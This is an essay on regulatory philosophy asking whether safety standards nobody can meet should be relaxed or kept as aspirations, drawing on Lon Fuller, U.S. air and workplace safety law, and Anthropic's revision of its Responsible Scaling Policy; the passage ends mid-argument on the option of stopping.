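# Should safety standards that nobody can meet be relaxed or kept as aspirations?

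## What makes a standard unmeetable, and what can be done with one

A safety standard limits how dangerous an activity may be or requires certain precautions. It is unmeetable if, at least for now, nobody it applies to can meet it and still carry on the activity. For example, the AI company Anthropic (2023) promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause the development or delay the release of stronger models whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required. By February 2026, the company thought some of the later safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action, and it replaced the promise with public goals (Anthropic, 2026).

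Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It wrote the policy for itself, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A rule for frontier developers might also require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". A law that required such evidence before release would have been unmeetable at the time.

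The definition includes the words "while carrying on the activity" because a company can satisfy almost any safety condition by abstaining from the activity it governs. Anthropic could always have kept its promise by pausing. People who call a standard impossible usually mean that it is impossible to meet without stopping. Whether stopping is acceptable is a separate question, and the answer may well differ between a town's water supply and a new AI model.

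### Four kinds of impossibility

Some standards are impossible to meet even in principle. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency sets a health goal for each contaminant it regulates in drinking water. The goal is the highest level at which the agency neither knows of nor anticipates any harm, and it is zero if the substance may do harm at any dose. *Maximum contaminant level goals for organic contaminants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists more than twenty substances with a goal of zero, including benzene and vinyl chloride. No treatment plant can remove every molecule of benzene, and no laboratory could confirm that it had. The closest equivalent in AI would be a requirement to prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. Testers can find dangerous behaviours, but no finite set of tests can show that a model has none.

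Other standards are impossible only with present technology. In 1970 the U.S. Congress gave each state three years from the approval of its plan to meet air standards that protected health. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide from three coal-fired power plants around St. Louis run by the utility Union Electric. The company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody had invented a scrubber (a device that takes sulphur out of smoke) good enough to comply, and that obeying the law was therefore "technically impossible". Congress had expected this difficulty. Edmund Muskie, the senator who managed the bill, had warned colleagues that industries might "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". In 1976 the Court called the law's requirements technology-forcing, meaning that Congress had set them beyond existing equipment to make firms develop something better. AI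 companies face a comparable gap in protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

A standard can also be possible to meet, but only with more expense or delay than anyone wants to accept. Union Electric could in theory have burned lower-sulphur coal, though its lawyer said that such coal was hard to get. In the federal appeals court, Chief Judge Gibson (1975), in *Union Electric Company, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*, recorded two quite different versions of the company's claim, that cost made compliance impossible or that compliance was manifestly against the public interest. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg, in *The Morality of Aspiration*, gives a farming example that illustrates the difference.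 Hardly anyone objects to laws that keep animal manure from polluting the land. Farmers could comply with those laws, but critics ask whether it is reasonable to hold them to so many expensive and complex rules.

A firm can meet some standards only if its competitors meet them too. A fishing crew that keeps to a safe catch while every other boat ignores the limit loses its income, and the fish disappear anyway. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Sometimes a firm needs help from others as well as restraint from competitors. RAND thought that its top level of security would probably require assistance from the national security community, so that standard is out of reach for two reasons.

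### Why the kind of impossibility matters

Neither time nor pressure can make a standard of zero benzene in water achievable. A binding rule of zero would either shut off the water or go unenforced, even if it were postponed by ten years. If a standard cannot be met only because the necessary scrubber has not been invented, waiting may be enough, and pressure may shorten the wait. A legislator who relaxes that limit at the first complaint may never learn whether engineers could have met it. But nobody knows beforehand whether the invention will arrive, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is unable to comply or has not tried.

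When cost is the obstacle, somebody has to decide how much the protection is worth and who should pay for it, and engineers cannot settle those questions. The firm knows its own costs better than anyone else and gains by overstating them, so it has a reason to describe an expensive standard as impossible. One firm's claim that it cannot meet a standard also does not show that nobody can, because a rival may already be meeting it.

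If a firm's compliance depends on its competitors, lowering the standard for that firm doesn't change what the others do, and the natural remedy is a rule that binds them all. It is harder to say what the firm should do in the meantime. In *The Morality of Law* (1969), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described two men who promise each other to give equal sums to the same charity. He thought that if one backs out, fairness ought to excuse the other. On his account, duties in general rest on some such reciprocity, and a duty can lapse when enough people stop honouring it. But this release covers duties whose only purpose was to maintain a pattern of cooperation that has since broken down. A developer owes the public a duty not to contribute to a catastrophe, and the public has not broken any commitment to the developer.

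Anthropic took roughly this view in 2023. A footnote to its policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if defences against a danger improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available from other sources. It could not reduce them simply because other companies' language models were just as dangerous, since that would start a "race to the bottom". One objection is that if a rival will create the same danger regardless, one company's abstention may protect nobody, and a duty that protects nobody has lost much of its point, even if the company still owes it to the public. The strength of this objection depends on how much danger one more developer adds.

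### Six choices

Whoever set an unmeetable standard can do six things with it.

| Choice | The written standard | Someone who falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce it | Stays as it is | Must stop the activity |
| Leave it unenforced | Stays as it is | Usually faces nothing, but could face a penalty at any time |
| Keep it as a declared goal | Stays, without a penalty | Faces criticism only |
| Postpone it | Keeps its level, with a later date | Has more time |
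| Lower it | Requires less of everyone | Complies, if the new level is within reach |
| Grant exemptions | Stays as it is for everyone else | Carries on with permission, often for a limited period |

The Senate committee behind the 1970 air pollution law concluded that existing sources of pollution should meet the standard "or be closed down". Missouri's authorities instead gave Union Electric one-year exemptions, called variances, that it could apply to extend.

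People rarely announce a policy of leaving a rule unenforced, but Fuller saw how legislators drift into one. Someone drafting a law against ruinous gambling may find no wording that separates it from a friendly game, and so may ban all gambling and trust prosecutors to pick out the harmful cases. Fuller warned that this practice, usually called selective enforcement, has dangerous consequences. Officials punish some violators of a rule that everyone breaks, for reasons the rule does not contain.

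The zero for benzene is a declared goal, and water companies are not fined for missing it. The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* provides for an enforceable regulation alongside the goal. EPA also publishes guidelines on the taste, smell and colour of water, which water systems are free to ignore but states may adopt as binding law, so a goal can serve as a draft for a later rule. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans.

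A company can lower a standard while appearing to keep it, by defining its requirements so that they are easy to meet. Anthropic had left its higher sets of safeguards largely undefined, and it acknowledged in 2026 that it could have defined them in ways that made compliance easy. It decided that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Openly relaxing a standard at least lets outsiders see what they have lost.

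The question "relax or keep?" obscures the differences between these choices. Enforcing a rule and ignoring it both count as keeping it, but enforcing it closes the power plant and ignoring it lets the plant run. Postponing and lowering both count as relaxing, but an engineer with a deadline five years away has a reason to keep working on the scrubber, while one with a permanently weaker limit may not. Turning the rule into a declared goal could count as either, because it keeps the wording but removes the penalty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi read Anthropic's revision as basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred it to the likely alternative, in which the company would have kept the commitments and silently broken them later.

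Who set the standard also matters. Union Electric had to ask public officials for its variances, but a company that writes its own policy can grant itself a variance, and the only penalty may be damage to its reputation.

### Duty and aspiration

The choice between a binding standard and a declared goal corresponds to Fuller's distinction between two moralities. The morality of duty consists of the basic rules without which people cannot live together, and breaking one is wrong. The morality of aspiration concerns excellence, the fullest use of human powers, and someone who does not reach it is criticized for falling short rather than for doing wrong. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, who likened the rules of duty to the rules of grammar, which a writer caniolate by making a mistake, and contrasted them with critics' advice on writing elegantly, where a writer can always improve.

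Fuller observed that, in practice, penalties are tied to duties and praise to aspirations. This is because people can recognise defective performance fairly reliably and write formal tests for it, while judgements of excellence are largely intuitive, and nobody should lose money or liberty because of an intuition. Fuller concluded that the law cannot compel anyone to be excellent and must work with duties.

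He pictured the range of moral demands as a scale with a pointer marking where duty stops and aspiration begins, and he thought most moral argument was a struggle over where the pointer should be. Van der Burg applies the picture to medicine. If the pointer is too low, a doctor bent on curing cancer may sacrifice her current patients. Setting it too high makes doctors practise defensively for fear of lawsuits and give worse care.

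Failing to meet a standard can still deserve criticism after the standard moves from duty to aspiration. Luban (2000), in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, points out that many aspirations are merely things that would be nice to do. He would like to play the piano, for example, and nobody blames him because he cannot. Fuller's aspirations, however, are moral, and a person who fails at them deserves criticism. By the same reasoning, a company that misses its declared safety goal has broken no rule but owes an explanation.

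Unmeetable safety standards concern harm to other people, which puts them at the bottom of Fuller's scale with duties such as the prohibition on killing, but their difficulty puts them at the top with aspirations. Van der Burg notes that demands normally grow weaker, vaguer and more open to personal interpretation further up the scale, yet a limit on sulphur dioxide is exact. People can therefore disagree about what failing to meet the same limit means. Someone who regards it as a duty thinks a plant that cannot comply should close, much as a surgeon who cannot operate safely should not operate. Someone who regards it as an aspiration expects the plant to fall short, and wants to know by how much and whether the gap is closing.

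Fuller remarked that duties mostly take the form "thou shalt not", which favours treating many safety standards as duties, because a prohibition is hardly ever impossible to obey. Any developer can follow the rule "Do not release the model without these safeguards" today by not releasing the model. But the argument is weaker where stopping is a poor option, so it has little force for drinking water. Developers who say that they cannot stop alone are in effect denying that it has force for them.

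Putting duties and aspirations in the same document also risks weakening the duties. Van der Burg cites the trade lawyer J.H. Jackson, who studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty. Jackson feared that if a treaty contained both obligations and aspirations, states might come to treat the obligations as aspirations too. A company that puts firm promises and distant goals in one safety policy runs the same risk, because readers inside and outside the company may not be able to tell which statements are promises.

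## The case for relaxing: a rule that cannot be obeyed stops working as a rule

Firms that want a safety standard lowered usually complain about its cost. Fuller's argument for lowering it is broader and does not depend on cost. A rule guides people by leaving them a way to comply. When they cannot comply, they have little reason to consult the rule, and the officials who enforce it gain a power that the legislature never meant to give them.

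### King Rex and the possibility of obeying

Fuller made the argument through a story about a king named Rex, who wanted to be remembered as a great lawgiver but "never even succeeded in creating any law at all, good or bad". Fuller turned Rex's eight failures into eight requirements. As Luban lists them, laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey in practice and stable over time, and officials should apply them as announced. INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, a teaching text, quotes Fuller on the sixth requirement: to give an order that nobody can carry out "is not to make law; it is to unmake law".

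The requirement that rules be possible to obey rests on a kind of bargain. Government tells citizens which rules it expects them to follow, and assures them that if they do, it will judge their conduct by those same rules. Fuller thought that once government had broken this bond completely, citizens no longer had any basis for a duty to obey. A standard that nobody can meet undermines the bargain from the start, because a firm that carries on the regulated activity can do nothing to earn the assurance. Luban describes the bargain as an exchange of burdens, in which citizens have to understand and comply with the rules, so the lawmaker has to make rules that people can understand and comply with. He compares the lawmaker to a lawyer whom several business partners hire to draft their agreement. If the agreement cannot be carried out, the lawyer has betrayed the partners, who were counting on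 it to run their business.

The philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Fuller's chief opponent, replied that the eight requirements only describe how to make law effectively, just as there are rules for poisoning effectively. A regulator doesn't need to settle that dispute, because many of the critics who denied that the requirements were moral accepted that rulers must follow them if they want people to obey.

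Scholars disagree about how important the sixth requirement is. The legal philosopher Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, traces most of the list to one idea, that people must be able to follow the law. They can follow a rule that is secret, written after the event or changed every week only by luck. On this reading, a standard nobody can meet is the clearest example of the defect that nearly all the requirements are meant to prevent. Luban puts generality first, together with the match between announced rules and what officials do, because these two separate law from mere management. He ranks obeyability lower, alongside stability, as part of what citizens may reasonably expect.

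The two rankings imply different objections to a zero limit for benzene. If Gardner's idea is the basic one, the limit is a bad law even if officials enforce it equally against every water company. If Luban's ranking is right, most of the damage comes later, when officials find they cannot enforce the limit and start making exceptions. Luban's ranking better fits the usual complaints about unmeetable standards, which tend to be about what officials do with the rule.

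Fuller sometimes wrote as if a rule that fails his tests were not law at all, which is a stronger claim than the case for relaxing needs. Gardner corrects him, saying that such a rule is still law, but defective as law. Luban gives the example of a visitor to a house who notices a bump on the wall that wiggles from side to side and does nothing, then realises that it is a broken light switch. Once the visitor recognises it as a switch, they already know what it ought to do and that it fails to do it. Likewise, an unmeetable standard can remain formally valid and still not do what people need a rule to do.

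This argument is weaker for a company's own policy. Fuller contrasted law with managerial direction, in which a superior gives orders toward a goal that subordinates share and may depart from general instructions when circumstances require. Luban reports that Fuller thought whether such orders can be obeyed matters only for efficiency. A sales director who sets a target nobody reaches may have managed badly but has not betrayed anyone's trust. Anthropic's promise to pause was closer to a manager's instruction than to a statute, because the company imposed it on itself and could revise it. Outsiders who relied on the promise have a different complaint, that the company changed it.

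### Five developers that all fail

Fuller called selective enforcement "already a pervasive part of the actual machinery of law enforcement". When nobody can meet a standard, officials will find it hard to avoid enforcing it selectively unless they are prepared to stop the regulated activity altogether.

Suppose a law forbids the release of a powerful AI model without a safety case showing that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, and sets a fine of $100 million for each breach. Five developers release models without an adequate safety case. The regulator has enough lawyers to prosecute one developer a year.

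If the regulator draws lots, each of the five developers has a one-in-five chance of paying the $100 million fine, or an expected fine of $20 million. But suppose the developers notice that officials tend to go after whoever criticises them. A developer that speaks out might then have a one-in-two chance of prosecution, and each of the other four a one-in-eight chance. Speaking out would raise that developer's expected fine from $20 million to $50 million, even though no legislature passed a law against criticising the regulator.

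All five developers broke the rule, so the breach cannot explain why only one was penalised. The reason must be something that distinguishes that developer from the other four, such as its size, its nationality, recent bad press or a minister's dislike of its founder. The developer will find the penalty hard to challenge, because the prosecutor can truthfully tell a court that it broke the law. Innocence is normally a citizen's best protection against a hostile official, but no developer has that protection when the rule cannot be obeyed.

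The developers' incentives change as well. Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on safety work that would halve the danger from its model but still leave it short of the standard. If officials choose whom to prosecute on other grounds, that work would not make prosecution less likely, but spending the same money on lobbyists might. A law meant to make developers care about safety would then give them a reason to seek the regulator's favor.

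Luban illustrates this with a story about a well-known philosophy professor who claimed to teach by questioning but had fixed answers in mind. Generations of students parodied the method. In the parody, the professor thinks of a number between 1 and 500 and asks one student after another to name it. One student guesses 15 and another guesses 96. Both are wrong, and the professor turns fiercely on the second. When a third happens to guess the number, 216, the professor asks the second whether she now sees her mistake. Students taught this way learn to study the professor and learn little philosophy.

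If the regulator prosecuted only the worst offender, as a defender of the standard could suggest, it would be enforcing a second standard, "do not be the worst of the five", which appears nowhere in the law. This would be better than prosecuting a critic, and it would give every developer a reason to improve. Traffic police do something similar when they stop only the fastest cars on a road where everybody speeds. But developers would have to guess how officials measure the second standard, and its level would move whenever a rival improved. If the second standard is a good one, the regulator can publish it and enforce it openly. That would mean relaxing the first standard, which is what critics of unmeetable rules are asking for.

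Another answer is to order all five developers to withdraw their models. This would remove the favouritism, and each developer could comply by not offering a model. The selective-enforcement argument therefore applies only to governments that would not really close the industry. If officials know in advance that they would never shut down all five, then by passing the law they are choosing to have discretion over whom to enforce it against, whether or not they intend to use it.

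### Inspectors and the rule book

Officials also need cooperation and information from the people they regulate. An inspector may spend a day in a factory, while its managers and workers have spent years there and know which machine jams and which shortcut people take on the night shift. In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan studied what they called regulatory unreasonableness, which means demanding compliance where it is impossible or does little to serve the rule's purpose. They argued that legalistic enforcement makes people less willing to cooperate with inspectors and share information. A manager who expects a penalty for every departure from the book has good reason to tell the inspector only what he or she asks about.

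The early history of the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows how a rule book can become unreasonable. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, recounts that the agency issued more than 4,000 general industry standards shortly after it began work. It took most of them from bodies such as the American National Standards Institute and the National Fire Protection Association, which had written them as voluntary guidelines for firms. OSHA made them compulsory, which in Fuller's terms moved the pointer up the scale and turned advice on good practice into duties.

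OSHA became notorious for requiring portable toilets for cowboys, but Viscusi thought the excessive detail of its ordinary rules mattered more. A handrail had to be between 30 and 34 inches high, with brackets no more than eight feet apart and at least three inches of clearance from the wall. It had to be two inches thick if made of hardwood and an inch and a half if made of metal pipe. Yet OSHA's machine standards were so narrow that they covered only 15 percent of machines.

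Detailed rules can also direct attention to the wrong danger. When OSHA examined deaths on oil and gas drilling rigs, it attributed one-sixth of them to equipment and facilities and more than half to poor operating procedures. Viscusi concluded that OSHA should stress training, but the new drilling standards OSHA proposed were mainly technical requirements. An inspector applying them could pass a rig where the crew's work habits are likely to cause a death.

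In October 1978 OSHA's head, Eula Bingham, eliminated or modified 928 regulations. Many of the changes were only editorial, but they softened the harshest criticism. This is modest evidence for relaxing standards. An agency can recover some respect by dropping rules that nobody will miss, although less criticism doesn't mean that workplaces became safer.

Hardly any of these rules were impossible to meet, since any competent carpenter can put a handrail at thirty-two inches. OSHA's experience is therefore mostly relevant to the other half of Bardach and Kagan's idea, compliance that achieves little. It is relevant to impossible standards only when the rules are taken together. Luban, criticising Fuller's scale of duty and aspiration, points out that never being negligent for even a second is a very demanding ideal, but it consists entirely of ordinary duties. Similarly, a factory may be able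 to obey each rule and still have little hope of obeying all of them every day. An inspector who wants to find a violation can then nearly always find one, and has much the same discretion as the official with five AI developers to choose from.

The loss of information could be worse in AI, because a regulator would depend heavily on developers to report how their models behave. If no developer meets the standard, every candid report proves a breach, and a developer that tests thoroughly produces stronger evidence against itself than a careless rival does. This part of the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, because Viscusi's history documents ridicule and resistance but does not show that firms hid hazards from OSHA.

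### Contempt that spreads

People who favour relaxing these standards often add that an impossible rule weakens other rules. Someone who breaks one law every day without consequence gets used to breaking the law, and may take other laws less seriously, even ones that are easy to obey.

Fuller made a version of this claim about morality in general. He wrote that some moralists keep trying to turn ideals into obligations, and that people subjected to this for too long may acquire "a lifelong distaste for the whole notion of moral duty". He believed that a duty works by resisting qualification, so that people don't reconsider it every time it becomes inconvenient. If people confuse ideals with duties, they may start to adjust their obligations by their own standards. Fuller's example is a poet who throws his wife into the river because he believes, perhaps correctly, that he will write better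 without her.

A milder form of this might happen at an AI company whose safety policy includes a rule nobody can meet. Once its engineers learn that the rule is there for show, they may doubt that the company means its other rules, even ones they could easily follow, such as reporting any theft of model weights within a day.

Fuller offered this as an observation and gave no measurements. Experiments on contempt for law, which come later, test whether it is true. Even if it is, a company could respond without relaxing the rule. The engineers lose respect for the rule because they watch people break it without consequences, so the company could instead enforce it and accept the delay.

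### What courts do with impossible demands

Luban notes that under common law, the law that judges in England and the United States have built up through their decisions, a party has a defence if a contract clause is impossible to carry out. A court will treat at least that clause as void. Luban is tempted to suppose that Fuller, a scholar of contracts, arrived at his eight requirements by asking what would make a valid contract between a government and its citizens.

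Much depends on the wording of the statute. The law that created OSHA directed it to assure safe conditions "so far as possible". In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the agency's limit on cotton dust, which harms textile workers, and read the law's feasibility provisions as requiring what is "capable of being done". Many employers had already achieved dust levels well below the limit. The Court's reading protects firms from technically impossible demands but gives them little protection from expensive ones, because the Court also ruled out weighing costs against benefits. According to Viscusi, OSHA's arsenic standard cost almost $70 million for each life it could be expected to save.

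Viscusi thought the Court had drawn an unrealistic line. People can reduce almost any risk if they spend enough money or time. Drivers could all make themselves safer by buying full-sized cars and staying below thirty-five miles an hour, but they don't because they value their time and fuel. A regulator who asks only whether a precaution is possible will therefore approve some whose benefits are far too small to justify their cost. But if the regulator treats high cost as a kind of impossibility, firms have an incentive to overstate their costs.

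Five years before the cotton dust case, the same Court accepted in the Union Electric case that Congress had deliberately written the 1970 air pollution law to force the development of new technology. The cotton dust case therefore does not establish that courts always excuse failure to meet an impossible standard.

### Strict liability and the price of an activity

Fuller's argument that a rule cannot be law if it demands the impossible faces a difficulty, because the law also holds people responsible for harm that no amount of care could have prevented. Under strict liability, a company that uses explosives must pay for the damage they cause even if it took every possible precaution. This looks like an impossible demand, yet courts routinely enforce it.

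According to Gardner, Fuller objected that strict liability demands the impossible, which Gardner thinks was a slip. A company liable for a fatal dynamite blast could have prevented it by buying less dynamite. A landlord liable because a tenant turned the house into a drug den could have chosen another tenant. People can nearly always avoid strict liability, but when they act they cannot be certain that they will.

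By this test, an unmeetable safety standard does better than strict liability in one respect. The firm using explosives cannot be sure of avoiding liability as long as it does any blasting, but an AI developer that faces an unmeetable condition for release can be sure of avoiding a breach by not releasing its model. Fuller's objection applies again when stopping is not a real choice, or when the standard arrives after people have committed themselves. One of Gardner's examples is a driver who parks legally and returns to find a new "no parking" sign. A developer that has already released its model when the law changes is in a similar position, at least until it has had time to withdraw the model.

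Fuller himself suggested a way to understand strict liability that avoids the difficulty. Elsewhere in the same book he observed that people do not generally have to answer for accidental harm, except when they take up an enterprise whose foreseeable risks they can treat as "an actuarial cost". On this view the law makes the blasting company pay for the harm it causes rather than ordering it to make explosives harmless, and the company can work out beforehand whether the job is worth it. Hart valued law for a similar reason, that it lets people learn the legal consequences of acting in certain ways and then choose. He opposed strict criminal liability because it weakens people's power to predict and control whether the state will punish them.

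The case for relaxing an unmeetable standard depends partly on who bears the loss when a defendant is excused. Gardner points out that in a civil case, the injured person bears it. Protecting the defendant from an unpredictable burden therefore leaves that burden with someone who may have had even less control over events. In a criminal case, sparing an offender prison does not send the victim there instead, and the offender cannot pass the penalty on to an insurer, as a civil defendant often can. Gardner concludes that private law may depart further from Fuller's requirements than criminal law may. For AI, the case for relaxing a law is strong if it would imprison executives for missing an unmeetable standard. The case is much weaker if the law makes developers compensate the people their models injure, even if no developer could have prevented the injury.

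A price would also deal with the favouritism among the five developers. Instead of fining one of them $100 million, the government could charge each of them $20 million a year for operating without an adequate safety case. It would raise the same amount, no official would choose who paid, and each developer would know the cost in advance. The charge could be lower for developers that came closer to the standard, so the $40 million of safety work might pay for itself. But developers would be buying permission to expose other people to a danger the law was meant to forbid. Although Hart wrote of costs and choices, he insisted that punishment is different from a tax on a course of conduct.

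## The case for keeping the standard: leverage, candour about risk and refusal to approve danger

### A "necessary myth"

The U.S. air pollution law of 1970 required EPA to limit pollutants in outdoor air to levels that would protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Its drafters assumed that each pollutant has a threshold, a concentration below which it does no harm. EPA would find the threshold and set the limit a little lower. By the time Congress revised the law in 1977, scientists had told Congress that they could find no such thresholds. If a pollutant does some harm at every concentration, only a limit of zero fully protects health, and reaching zero would mean closing power plants and factories and ending driving.

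In 1977 a House committee admitted that the assumption of a safe threshold "appears to be false", but called the threshold "a necessary myth to permit the setting of some standards". Congress kept the law's wording. Edmund Muskie told the Senate he wished EPA could set limits that fully carried out the law, but said its administrator had found no threshold and so had to make "a pragmatic judgment".

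The lawyer Christopher Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement* (2006), argues that Congress imposed an impossible duty on purpose. He compares the law to the ropes Ulysses had himself tied with so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to them. Congress wanted clean air but expected industry to wear down whoever had to deliver it. Clean air benefits everybody a little, while a few powerful industries pay most of the cost, so they have far more reason than the public to keep lobbying after the law passes.

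Congress could also guess that the industries would say controls cost too much, the science is uncertain, the equipment doesn't exist and they need more time. If EPA had to weigh those arguments, every new limit would begin with a fight over them. Giovinazzo thinks absolute wording rules them out when officials decide whether to act at all. He compares it to the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make any law abridging freedom of speech. Judges don't read those words literally, and American law still punishes libel, perjury and fraud, but a legislator who wants to restrict speech starts at a disadvantage.

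Officials can work with such a law because its absolute wording covers only the duty to act, and they have wide discretion over how to carry it out. In *Chevron* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court let EPA treat a whole plant as one source of pollution, so a factory could add a polluting machine if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Environmental lawyers objected that Congress had wanted the fastest possible improvement in air quality, but they lost because Congress had not defined "source".

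### Feasibility and cost in the Supreme Court

Union Electric, the St. Louis utility that said it could find no adequate scrubber, asked the courts to set aside EPA's approval of Missouri's plan, arguing that compliance was impossible. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court refused, without deciding whether the company was right about the scrubbers. It held that Congress had intended claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to EPA's decision on a state plan. The House bill would have required healthy air "within a reasonable time". The Senate bill required it within three years, whether or not that was possible, and Congress chose the Senate's deadline.

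The company could still plead impossibility elsewhere. It could ask Missouri for more lenient treatment or a variance, and perhaps sue in state court if Missouri refused. The governor could ask EPA for a two-year extension at the outset, or later for a one-year postponement if the plant was essential to public health or welfare. When EPA found a violation, it could order compliance within a "reasonable" time, taking good-faith efforts into account, instead of going to court. None of these routes changed the national limit. The company had to ask for relief, justify the request and often return the next year, so impossibility could delay its duty to comply but not remove it.

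In 1997 EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles, pollutants for which it could identify no clearly safe level. Trucking companies and other industries argued that an agency choosing any limit above zero must be weighing something besides health, and should do so openly by comparing costs with benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Justice Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices on this point, held that the law "unambiguously bars cost considerations" when EPA sets the limits. The industries had also pointed out that a very strict limit could damage health by closing factories and impoverishing their workers. Scalia called this "unquestionably true", but replied that Congress had known it and allowed for costs in other parts of the law, such as those on deadlines.

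Justice Breyer reached the same result for a more practical reason. If a law aims to force invention, the cost of complying includes the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can estimate that cost well, and people can argue about the estimates for years. Giovinazzo cites a study of twelve environmental programmes in which both government and industry had overestimated the cost every time. In eleven of the twelve, the estimate was more than double the real figure.

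Breyer also denied that Congress had demanded the impossible. He wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that people call football equipment safe although they would reject the same risk in drinking water. Giovinazzo thinks this obscures the problem. People tolerate the risks of football because they get something in return, and whatever they would have to give up to avoid a risk is a cost. An official who cared only about health would have no reason to set a limit above zero. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant found that EPA's own evidence showed significant harm at levels the new limits allowed, including deaths from fine particles. Giovinazzo concludes that EPA must have considered cost without saying so. The industries suspected the same. Scalia answered in a footnote that proof of this would be grounds for striking down the limits but not for changing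 the law.

### Does the leverage work?

An unattainable standard had a practical effect in Washington, D.C. The area had to meet the ozone limit by 1999 but could not, because so much pollution blew in from states upwind. EPA extended the deadline and, because the failure was not the area's fault, spared it the stricter controls that the law attached to an extension. A federal appeals court struck this arrangement down in 2002. The stricter controls could reduce the area's own pollution, even though they would not have brought it into compliance.

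The legal scholar John Dwyer, a leading critic of such laws, thought that legislators take credit for voting for health and leave agencies with an impossible job. An agency that regards its duty as absurd may then put off acting. Giovinazzo replies that industries will fight any law that costs them money, and that a law based on costs and benefits would give them figures to manipulate.

Something like Dwyer's fear came true with carbon dioxide. In 2003 EPA declared that it had no authority under the law to regulate the gas. Its reasons included cost and scientific uncertainty, two of the excuses that Congress had tried to rule out, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2007, and in 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which gave it a basis for regulating them. It rescinded the finding on 12 February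 2026. Evidently, an agency that wants to escape an absolute duty can attack the finding that triggers it. Massachusetts, California and others challenged the rescission, and the case was still pending in November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

The other half of Giovinazzo's arrangement has weakened too, because it relied on judges to defer to EPA's reasonable readings of unclear provisions, and the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Officials now have less room to be practical about an impossible law. Congress can bind a future agency, but the commitment lasts only if others refuse to release the agency from it.

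Giovinazzo counts the large fall in air pollution under the 1970 law as a success for overstatement. But the law also lets EPA consider cost in some of its rules, such as those for new factories. A fair test would compare the results of the absolute provisions with those of the cost-sensitive ones.

### Showing how far practice falls short

A strict standard can also be worth keeping because it shows how far conditions are from safe. Suppose a chemical starts to harm people at 10 units per cubic metre of air, and the level around even the cleanest plant in the country is 40. If the regulator bases the limit on harm and sets it at 10, every plant fails, and the figures show that the air contains at least four times as much of the chemical as it should. If the limit is instead set at 40 because that is the best any plant achieves, the cleanest plant passes. The air around it is no safer, but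 the official figures no longer show that the level is 30 units above the point where harm begins.

The difference matters again when somebody invents a better filter that brings the level down to, say, 25. A plant with a limit of 10 is still in breach, so its owner has a reason to buy the filter at once. If the limit is 40, the owner has no such reason until the regulator hears about the filter and revises the limit, and therefore has an incentive not to mention it.

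RAND measured security against the threat and judged that nobody could yet protect model weights from the most capable attackers. A developer that defined adequate security as the best anyone in the industry currently manages could have reported the same security measures as a success.

A regulator can, however, publish the gap without making anyone legally responsible for closing it. EPA does this for drinking water, where it sets a goal of zero benzene and enforces a separate limit. Defenders of a binding standard may answer that a goal with no consequences gets little attention. A breach of the law gives journalists a story, and the 1970 air law let private citizens sue violators. But this is an argument about leverage. If the aim is only to inform the public, publishing both the goal and the enforced limit works better than publishing a single number.

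They also do it better than the clean air law did. EPA presented its ozone limit as a judgement about health alone, so readers would naturally have assumed that air meeting the limit was safe. Giovinazzo accepts that Congress gave up some openness to give the law more force. He even defends the Supreme Court for not explaining how EPA could ignore cost, because admitting that cost plays a part would have invited more weighing of cost. The leverage he describes therefore requires officials not to be fully frank about how they chose the limit, so someone who values a strict standard for its honesty cannot use his argument to defend it.

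Basing a standard on the harm it should prevent also requires knowing where that harm begins. Toxicologists can often estimate this for a chemical. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so a limit on that chance would depend partly on guesswork and partly on how much risk people think is acceptable.

### The option of stopping

If a rule allows an activity only when it is safe, people can always comply by not doing it. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in a footnote to the Union Electric decision, writing that no plan is infeasible in a literal sense because "offending sources always have the option of shutting down".

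This directly answers Fuller's complaint about laws that nobody can obey. A licensing office orders a driver with failing eyesight not to drive, and he can obey that order even though he can't make himself see better.

A developer that stops can reduce the danger even if its rivals carry on, although developers object that stopping would then be pointless. The effect depends on how the danger arises. Suppose that each of five developers independently runs a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If one stops and the other four carry on, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent, so stopping removes nearly all the danger that developer was adding.

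Suppose that the danger comes only from whoever first builds a certain kind of system, and that somebody is bound to build it. A careful developer would run a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and its closest rival would run a 10 percent risk. If the careful developer doesn't build it, the rival will, and the risk will be 10 percent instead of 5.

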